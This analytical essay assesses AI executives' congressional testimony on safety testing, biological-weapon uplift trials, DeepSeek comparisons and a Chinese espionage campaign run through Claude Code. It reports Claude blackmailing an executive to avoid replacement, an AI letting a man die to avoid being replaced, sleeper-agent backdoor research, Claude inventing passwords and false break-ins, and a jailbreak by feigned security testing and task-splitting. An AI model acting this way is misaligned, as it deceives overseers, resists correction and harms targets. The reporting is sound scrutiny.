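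On dangerous capabilities, Altman's written answers of June 22 directed Kennedy to a "concise list of safety challenges" on page 4 of the system card. That page names 12 areas of risk rather than tests. They include cybersecurity and weapons, but also economic impacts and users' overreliance on the model, which are not dangerous capabilities in the usual sense. The following pages describe some of the tests OpenAI ran, but Kennedy would have had to compile a list of them himself.

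Altman told Kennedy that the tests a model must pass before release are extensive for a completely new model, and that a small change to an existing model gets only some of them. Models with technical features comparable to those already released do not go to the safety board, though they may still receive a range of evaluations. His explanation described some of the procedure but left OpenAI to decide what counts as comparable.

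Altman may have left out the list because OpenAI had no fixed one. He wrote that standardised evaluations for dangerous capabilities were still under development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If so, he needed to tell Kennedy this plainly, because five weeks earlier he had recommended that Congress make such tests a condition of releasing a model. A senator drafting that law would have wanted to know that the company proposing it had few fixed pass marks of its own. Altman did offer to discuss the process further with Kennedy or his staff, but anything they learned that way would have been private.

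### "Publication of evaluation results"

In his written testimony to Congress, Altman also called it "vital" that AI companies test models internally and externally before release, and he included "publication of evaluation results" among the requirements they should meet. When Blumenthal suggested independent laboratories to issue scorecards for AI models, Altman called it a great idea and said companies should also publish the strengths and weaknesses they find in their own tests.

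OpenAI launched its next major release, GPT-4o, on May 13, 2024, with a brief summary of its safety testing, but did not publish a full system card until August 8. GPT-4's card had appeared in the same month as the model. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers took part, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages. This was an improvement on the mostly Western group of 2023.

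The outside testing ran from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it. Testing may have continued after the launch partly because OpenAI held back the model's new voice features until later in the summer, and testers needed time with those. Even so, ten weeks is much less than the six months that Altman had given the Senate as an example of how OpenAI worked.

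By then, former employees were complaining in public. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests to meet the launch date. Journalists had also revealed that departing staff risked losing their shares in the company if they criticised it, so the earlier silence of OpenAI's employees is weak evidence that the testing had gone well.

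On July 22, four Senate Democrats and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wrote to Altman. Brian Schatz of Hawaii led the group. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release, and whether it would publish assessments of the effects of models it had already deployed.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. He wrote that a Deployment Safety Board approves the release of models above a certain capability level, and that OpenAI was moving towards an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model. He also reported that OpenAI had opened an anonymous line for employees' concerns in March and had cancelled the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. He was more specific about employees' rights than about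 tests, and did not state the capability level above which a model needs the board's approval.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, pressed Altman on that omission on August 8, the day the GPT-4o card came out. They quoted his words about publishing evaluation results and contrasted them with the reports about India and GPT-4o. They asked for the threshold, an account of every time a product had bypassed safety procedures, and a chart showing who could veto a release. They gave him two weeks to answer.

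However, Warren and Trahan did not ask for evaluation results. They asked about whistleblowers, Altman's personal investments and the review process. Process questions are useful because a test score doesn't show whether a company skipped a review. But a company can answer them in general terms, as Altman had answered Kennedy, and members would still have had no way to check the percentages from 2023.

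The two lawmakers also asked whether the AI Safety Institute could delay or stop a release. Three weeks later, the institute announced an agreement with OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release and have it give the company feedback on safety. The announcement mentioned no power to block a release. In December the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their own tests of o1, a newer OpenAI model. This was closer to what Altman had recommended in 2023 than anything OpenAI had published about GPT-4, because outsiders ran the tests and wrote the report.

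### The former employees' hearing

On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had left the leading AI companies. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, credited the company with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He feared it would miss dangerous capabilities in future systems. Helen Toner had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. Toner testified that the experience had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake.

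Saunders also contradicted part of Altman's 2023 testimony. Altman had written that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls" and had measures to prevent insiders from taking its models. Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass those controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Both statements could be partly true, since strict controls can still have weaknesses. But Saunders's account deserves more weight because he described specific failures that he said existed while he worked there, whereas Altman gave a general assurance.

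He still provided no documents, so the senators could not examine the security flaws he described, just as they could not examine OpenAI's test prompts. His most alarming claim about a model's abilities was that o1, which OpenAI had released five days before he testified, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This claim was easier to check because OpenAI had reported the same finding in the model's system card.

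Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, to testify before the Commerce Committee, mainly about competition with China and the chips, energy and data centres that AI requires. He seems to have cited no safety-test results, published or unpublished. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to require government approval before companies release AI systems, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had told Kennedy that he would first create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards.

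## Anthropic's study of AI and biological weapons, 2023

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told the Senate what Anthropic had learned about AI and biological weapons. The senators had no document like the GPT-4 system card to check his claims against. His testimony combined a research finding, a forecast and a set of policy proposals. These need to be assessed separately, because someone could accept the finding and still doubt the forecast, or doubt both and still want the policies.

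### The finding, the forecast and the policies

Anthropic spent six months studying whether current models could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon. Amodei reported that they could supply some of them, though unreliably, and called this a first sign of risk. This finding does not establish whether the models' answers would bring a reader any closer to making a weapon, or whether the reader could have found the information elsewhere. Amodei implied that the models had filled in some of the steps that people can't look up.

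He also cited people who had heard more about the study, saying that Anthropic had briefed officials in the US government and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". His oral statement mentioned only the government officials. He named nobody in either version and did not say whether the officials had examined the work or only heard a summary. An official could reasonably find a first sign of danger disquieting without accepting any prediction of when the rest of the danger would arrive.

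Amodei called the forecast of a substantial risk within two to three years a "straightforward extrapolation". To explain the general trend behind it, he wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled about every year.

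Multiplying those rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years, in what goes into a model. To draw a conclusion about weapons from this, a reader would also need to know how success on each step had changed as models grew, and Amodei gave no figures for that.

The error rates matter because building a weapon requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a plan needs ten correct answers and the user can't recognise a wrong one. A model that is right half the time would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that is right 90 percent of the time would succeed about once in three. So a model could look harmless for years and then suddenly become useful, as Amodei feared. It could also stay useless for a long time if it kept getting one or two steps wrong.

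Amodei's wording grew firmer during the hearing. His prepared statement described a "substantial risk", but he told Blumenthal that biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". A substantial risk might be one in five, whereas "likely" normally means more than half. He offered no further evidence between the two statements. Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations, and Amodei said he would target "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" for having restraints in place.

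He proposed that the United States secure its supply of AI chips, chip-making equipment and trained models. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, even if this led to "a substantial slowdown in AI development". He also called for funding for research on measurement, much of it through the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The study supports the second and third proposals fairly well. If a developer finds early signs of danger that it can't measure reliably, better tests are a sensible response, and they would also show whether the forecast was coming true. The study is less relevant to chip controls, since much of the case for them was about keeping ahead of other countries. Amodei also warned about openly released models, which a developer can't withdraw or monitor. He thought the existing ones posed relatively limited risks but that the trend was dangerous.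 Any restriction on them would depend heavily on the forecast and would affect Anthropic's competitors rather than Anthropic.

### What the senators asked

In his opening remarks, Blumenthal had attributed the two-year date for the biological danger to several witnesses, but of the three oral statements that followed, only Amodei's gave a date. Blumenthal also praised the witnesses for "objective, fact-based views", though the senators had almost none of the facts behind Amodei's view.

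The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript contains one question about how Anthropic ran the study. Blumenthal recalled the company that had used graduate students and asked whether a law should set qualifications for the people who test models. Amodei agreed that testers need a very high level of expertise, but he cautioned against fixed requirements. A company can trust a test, he said, and "find out later that that really wasn't the case". His answer was candid, but nobody followed up by asking how Anthropic knew that its own test was reliable.

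No senator asked which models the experts had tested, how often the answers were wrong, or whether the subcommittee could see the data, either. Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, chips from Taiwan and low-paid data workers in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar focused on elections and scams, and Marsha Blackburn on privacy and musicians. These were legitimate subjects, but the public record shows no attempt to test the hearing's most alarming claim. Some senators may have taken up the offer of a private briefing.

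The senators did discuss access to company data, but in connection with social media. Klobuchar asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, why outside researchers needed it. He said he had spent three years negotiating an agreement with a large platform, which then dropped it. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal added that academics without commercial ties are well placed to judge a claim. Both answers also applied to the biology study by Anthropic, whose chief executive was testifying alongside them.

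News coverage spread the claim. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) opened with the concern in both parties and quoted Amodei's account of the finding.

### What Anthropic and Gryphon disclosed

The next day, Anthropic described the study in a blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with its model and to "jailbreak" it, or get around its refusals. They used a private version without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public one. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but more frequent in some.

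One person working full time could complete 150 hours in less than four weeks. That is a respectable amount of time for red-teaming, but less than "intensive study" over six months suggests. The post also included an assessment that Amodei had not given the senators. Anthropic thought that models without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology and enable tasks that the person could not otherwise do, but that both effects were "likely small today". A legislator would have wanted to hear that assessment along with the forecast. Anthropic added that simple changes in training could "meaningfully reduce harmful outputs", but again gave no figure.

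The experts came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, gave the fullest public account in December 2023, at a forum held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. According to the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), his team wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon. They asked each at least ten times, because a model gives different answers to the same question. The models got almost all the questions right at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

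"At least sometimes" is a low standard, since a model that answered correctly once in ten tries would meet it. A novice would have no way of knowing which of the ten answers to believe. An expert could probably identify the correct one but would need the help less.

| Part of the study | What the public learned in 2023 | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Several dozen questions | The questions, and which steps the models filled in |
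| Testers | Gryphon staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology | How many there were |
| Scoring | Whether answers were accurate | The standard for accuracy, and who applied it |
| Error rates | "Often" wrong, but right at least sometimes on almost all questions | The rate for any question or for the whole set |
| Trend | Earlier versions did significantly worse | The scores of any version |
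| Comparison group | None in the red-teaming | Nothing, as far as is known |

The trend in the models' performance is the best public support for the forecast. Casagrande's team tested versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. He concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later, models that could really help with misuse might already exist. Unlike the growth in chips, this evidence is about the models' ability to help with misuse. But without scores, it doesn't show how fast the models improved, so it can't distinguish a two-year forecast from a ten-year one.

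### The missing comparison

Anthropic's claim that a model could speed someone up "relative to solely having internet access" was a judgment. The post listed the experiment that would test it, a comparison with a search engine, as future work. In December, Casagrande called it a "major shortcoming" that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to show how much the models could help a malicious person.

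In the autumn, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the sources behind a policy paper on the dangers of releasing powerful models openly. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn judged Anthropic's statements to be the best evidence among them, but still insufficient because they rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information on the internet, and whether a person with textbooks or journal subscriptions would gain anything from the model.

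A second objection was that making a biological weapon takes more than information. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argued that the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only in a laboratory, and that AI can't replicate it. If she is right, a novice could get answers to every question in Gryphon's set from a model and still be far from making a weapon. Casagrande told Semafor that the models were much more capable in science than he had expected. Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

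Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were "highly sensitive". That is a convincing reason to withhold the questions and answers, and even a table of scores by step could show an attacker where a model was worth consulting. It is a less convincing reason to withhold the size and design of the test, which Casagrande later described without apparent harm. Secrecy doesn't explain the lack of a comparison with the internet, because Anthropic had not yet run one.

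### Planning trials with a control group

Researchers began to fill that gap within months. In the usual study, one group uses the internet and another uses the internet plus a model, and both plan an attack on paper. Experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them, and the difference in grades between the groups is the uplift.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran an early trial with Gryphon's help. Casagrande told Schumer's forum that, in the preliminary results, teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. RAND published its report in January 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a trial of 15 teams with no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the model made no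 difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 64 percent of the time.

Both accounts can be true if an overall grade hid a better operational one. Still, the December statement alone would have worried people more than the published result warranted, although Casagrande did warn that the trial had few teams. RAND's teams also used models with their safeguards on, which often refused to answer. The result fits Anthropic's view that the effect in 2023 was probably small, but it has almost no bearing on the forecast, which was about later models without guardrails.

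OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4 around the same time. Semafor reported that the company had found the model posed "at most" a slight risk of helping someone create a biological threat.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described the trials behind this decision in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), where "LLMs" means large language models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

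The groups with Claude did much better and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Gupta and colleagues report score ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. These are large effects, but a plan with 2.53 times the score is not 2.53 times as likely to work. Anthropic did not say in its post how many people took part.

Amodei's testimony had lacked a trial like this one, which came 22 months later and included an internet-only group and a model without safeguards. But Anthropic's conclusion was weaker than his forecast. The company wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education, and it called the safeguards precautionary. It also described AI-assisted biological attacks as unlikely but high-impact, and said its own staff debated the size of the risk. Anthropic had shared models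 with government testers in the United States and Britain before release, but its post did not include any of their results on biology.

A larger trial in 2026 did not find the same effect. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon and the rest at the consultancy Nemesys Insights, collected plans from 527 red teams across all four kinds of weapon. For biology, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. Some planned with a model from the start, some without one, and some wrote a plan and revised it with a model the next day. The researchers set the criteria in advance and counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and reasonably large.

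The model sometimes gave instructions that experts rated as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, because the two companies tested different models and Amazon's researchers had a stricter standard for what counted. But the difference is a good reason not to generalize from either company's trial to other AI models.

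The most recent example is less informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to see whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. The developer acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was an outlier, yet concluded that neither model materially helped novices. That conclusion does not follow, because without an internet-only group the trial could not distinguish two equally helpful models from two useless ones.

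### Tests on screen and in the laboratory

A written plan is still far from a weapon, so other researchers have studied narrower skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the odds of answering computer-based biology problems correctly were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and just over 17 percent with models.

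That improvement is statistically solid, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong. On a test of practical virology problems, they scored about 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for the control group. The advantage disappeared on one long exercise for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspected that giving everyone the paper had turned a search for information into a reading task, which suggests that much of the models' help was in finding the right material.

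The models' own test scores have risen faster than those of the people using them. Anthropic reported that within a year, Claude went from doing worse than leading specialists on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably beating them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live disease-causing virus. This is the published evidence that comes closest to Amodei's prediction that models would fill in all the missing pieces, though a novice may still be unable to carry out correct instructions.

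Anthropic had tried to measure this in 2024 with a pilot in a real laboratory. The pilot found no uplift, but it had only eight participants and used basic procedures. All of the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. From late June to late August 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers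 registered the design beforehand, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The funders advised on parts of the design but did not control it.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on most individual tasks, particularly growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group. It also got further through the procedures at nearly every stage. When the researchers pooled all the data after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

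The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Before it began, the researchers assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also covered only part of the process of making a weapon, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

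Participants who had AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that text does not convey some skills well.

A later paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), complicates that reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one task that began with a choice of materials, a problem anyone could solve on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong ones and used those. Only 29 ended up with an approach that could have worked, and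 12 of them succeeded.

That is a success rate of up to 41 percent among novices who had the right plan. Many of the others failed after a model gave them bad advice, so poor manual skill explains less of the result than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable but still needs to be tested.

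In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge the argument from tacit knowledge more broadly, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trials support them in part. Novices grew cells more easily than expected, with or without AI, but about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. Inexperience is evidently still an obstacle, though a determined person could take longer than eight weeks.

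### How the forecast turned out

The two to three years in Amodei's prediction ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He was broadly right about the information models could provide. The mid-2025 models still fitted his 2023 description, filling in some steps and getting others wrong. By 2026, models could accurately guide users through much harder procedures and no longer made some of the errors that had misled the novices a year earlier.

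The published evidence so far does not support his claim about what people can do with that knowledge. He told the senators that the change would enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". No trial described here shows that, and the best laboratory study found at most a modest benefit. Blumenthal's shorter version of the claim has the least support. The two years ended during Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, in which novices with the leading models did about as badly as novices without them.

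That study was also too early to settle the matter, because its participants finished in August 2025, using models that are now more than a year old. A forecast of "substantial risk" is hard to refute, because a risk can be real and not materialise. The written version of Amodei's forecast also applied only if developers did not install guardrails, which Anthropic and others have since done. The fair tests are therefore those that removed the guardrails, as Anthropic did in its planning trial and Hong and colleagues largely did in the laboratory.

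The companies have since repeated the warning. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its next generation of models to significantly increase the risk of biological weapons, even from people with no scientific background. A year later, as the period Amodei had given was ending, he and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft jointly warned Congress about AI and biological weapons, according to Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026).

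In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), a physician, counted five cases in *Anthropic report*. The cases are worrying, but they involve trained scientists, whereas Amodei's 2023 warning was about people without that expertise. The word "could" also matters, because much legitimate research on dangerous germs would look similar from the outside.

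## Anthropic's witnesses on model behaviour and Chinese hacking, 2025

In 2023 Amodei described a study of Anthropic's own model. In 2025 two of his colleagues made claims to House committees about how a Chinese competitor's models compared with Claude and how Chinese hackers had used Claude to break into other organisations.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified on June 25 to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified on December 17 to two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee. Clark mixed published research with unpublished results, and it is hard to tell them apart in his written testimony, whose only footnote cites an article about semiconductor factories.

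### The blackmail test and "sleeper agents"

The best-known result Clark cited had been published. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some scenarios Claude threatened to reveal the affair.

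Clark told the members that this was an extreme experiment and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. He did not say how often Claude tried blackmail, and "some scenarios" could mean a few or nearly all. He also said that models from every major AI lab did similar things when tested, without naming any. But Anthropic had published this work, so a member's staff could look up what he left out. Outsiders could also test Claude or a competitor's model with a similar scenario.

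Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a related experiment that Anthropic had released the week before. In it, an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Krishnamoorthi asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark began to explain that Anthropic puts its models into edge cases and studies what they do. Krishnamoorthi took that as a yes, and Clark said, "Correct" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025). Again, no one told the members how often this happened.

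Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether the blackmail result should worry him. Clark said no, because AI companies do this safety research "and publish it openly". That is a weak reason, since publishing a fault does not repair it. He had already given a better one, that the behaviour had appeared only in a contrived test. His answer also fits poorly with his own written testimony, which included pages of unpublished results.

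Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said yes and described Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to seem harmless until a trigger word or phrase appears. Such a model might then start writing insecure code. The research shows that a developer could build a model like this, but not that any Chinese developer has done so, and Clark called the threat "potential". He added that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a model for such behaviour, but gave no basis for the estimate.

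Clark drew a broader lesson from the sleeper-agent work, writing that some risks are hard to test for, "which underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". The research supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If tests can miss a hidden behaviour, they can miss it in an American model too, so a developer's assurance that its model passed is less reliable.

### Unpublished comparisons with DeepSeek

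Most of the unpublished findings were in an addendum to Clark's written testimony. Anthropic had tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and its May update. Clark gave far more numbers than Amodei had in 2023.

| Test | Original R1 | Updated R1 | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up when asked to accelerate another AI model's training | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Claude Sonnet 3.6), 200% (Claude Opus 4) |
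| Score out of 100 on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens | about 17 | about 22 | about 50 (Claude Sonnet 3.7), over 80 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Refusals of 24 concerning questions about biological weapons | not given | 4 | 13 and 12 (two Claude 4 models) |

Anthropic also tested the models on ten difficult hacking challenges. The updated R1 solved three of them on every attempt, while the original had not solved any challenge more than about 80 percent of the time. The updated version's overall success rate was still lower than Claude Sonnet 4's. Clark concluded from results like these that each version of R1 was about six months behind the best American models when it was released.

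He included one finding that went against his theme. On the hardest questions in one evaluation of biological weaponization, R1 beat both human experts and the newest Claude models. A witness choosing only convenient results would probably have left this one out, so including it makes his other findings somewhat more credible.

Clark argued that tests like these need to stay private so that developers can't game them. He wrote that some public tests had suggested R1 was close to the best American models, but that Anthropic's private tests showed it was not. The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold the questions, but an outsider who can't see them can't tell whether DeepSeek's model did unusually well on familiar public questions or Anthropic's tests, which the company also used on its own models, suited Claude.

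If the 24 questions count as independent trials, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 4 refusals against 12 only about 3 percent of the time, so Claude was probably more cautious. But the two Claude models still answered 11 and 12 of the questions, all of which experts had rated as concerning. One of them refused exactly half, which met the "expected 50% refusal threshold" that Clark mentioned without explaining who had set it.

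His spoken claims went further than these figures. He told Krishnamoorthi that DeepSeek tests for alignment with CCP doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". A model with no safety training would be unlikely to refuse four questions about biological weapons, although it might have learned to refuse from its training data.

Krishnamoorthi had just shown the committee a much simpler comparison, in which his staff asked Claude and DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy lifestyle. Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote it. One prompt is weak evidence of how either model usually behaves, but anyone with access to both could repeat the test, while nobody could do that with the 24 questions.

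After the hearing, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, sent Clark a written question that cited Anthropic's "internal testing" of R1. She wrote that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark did not correct this in his answers of September 10, but he repeated the figures of 4, 13 and 12, from which she could have worked out that Claude refused only about half the time.

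He added, however, that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". He had not said this so plainly in June. As with Anthropic's 2023 biology study, the more reassuring assessment came out only after the hearing.

No member asked to see the DeepSeek test questions or outputs, even in confidence. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, came closest when he asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks, even if only to verify that a company was meeting its own standards. Clark thought it was too early, and said industry and government first had to design and agree on tests, ideally within a year. In September he wrote that Anthropic's national security expertise was "limited relative to the federal government", and that the government needed to develop tests that people would broadly accept as legitimate. That point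 also applies to the results he had given the committee.

### The espionage campaign

On November 13, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying operation. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September and traced it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code on its own.

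The attackers got past Claude's training to refuse such work by claiming to be employees of legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. A human chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After a human approved the next step, Claude used the weaknesses to get in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

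The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful". Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary under the same title, the company estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

### How Anthropic could know

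Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure it can monitor, so it could see the attackers' requests and the model's responses. It based the 80 to 90 percent figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. These are good evidence that software was driving the attack, since no person can type several requests a second for long.

The figure is imprecise because Anthropic described what it was a percentage of in several ways. It was a share of "tactical operations" in the full report and of "the campaign" in the summary, while Graham told the House subcommittees that it was a share of the work "that previously required humans to do". It doesn't seem to be a share of time. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude ran for one to four hours and the human spent 2 to 10 minutes; in the other, Claude ran for two to six hours and the human spent 5 to 20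 minutes. The human share of the time was therefore around 3 to 5 percent, well below the 10 to 20 percent Anthropic gave.

The estimate also leaves out the attackers' work outside Claude, which Anthropic acknowledged it could not see. The group had to build the software that coordinated the attack, choose its targets and check Claude's results. Checking took extra effort because Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic thinks the group also passed its access to other teams. Counting all this work would raise the human share, though nobody outside the group knows by how much.

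Claude sometimes reported successful break-ins that had not happened, which also complicates the count of real ones. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the handful it counted, but did not say how. The victims could presumably confirm the break-ins, but Anthropic did not name any of them.

Anthropic's summary originally gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. To its credit, the company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. But an outsider could not have checked either version against the logs.

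### The missing indicators

Some security researchers complained that they could check nothing in Anthropic's 13-page report, which contains no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, and security companies usually publish them when they describe a hacking campaign. Other organisations can then search their own records for the same traces. A match shows that they were targets too and gives the original report a second source.

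Graham's testimony comes closest to a reply. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the printed record of the December hearing, he wrote that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI labs with which it has agreements to exchange threat information.

He did not say why Anthropic had not published them. It may have had good reasons, for example if investigators were still watching the attackers' network or if some details could have identified victims. Fingerprints of files would have been of limited use because the group relied mostly on freely available tools that legitimate security testers also use, but internet addresses and domain names don't have that problem. Anthropic probably did not need to hide its discovery from the attackers, since it had banned their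 accounts and then announced the operation publicly.

Graham did explain why Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group, which its November report had not done. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its location, targets that matched the CCP's known interests, and operators who kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The working hours are suggestive but easy to fake, and many groups might want to spy on the same targets. The network evidence is probably the strongest of the three, but outsiders would have needed the indicators to examine it.

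### Why an incident is harder to check than a test

Outside researchers can repeat the blackmail test. If Anthropic had exaggerated, people running similar scenarios would keep getting milder results, and the company knew this when it published. The espionage campaign was a single event, so an outsider checking Anthropic's account has to look for traces of it outside the company's logs.

The number of such traces depends on the claim. The victims' own records could show whether the break-ins happened. Intelligence agencies, or companies that had seen the same network before, could judge who was responsible. But Anthropic holds almost all the evidence of how much of the work Claude did. Publishing the indicators would therefore have helped to confirm the campaign and perhaps the culprit, but would have done little to confirm the claim that made the report famous, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent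 of the work.

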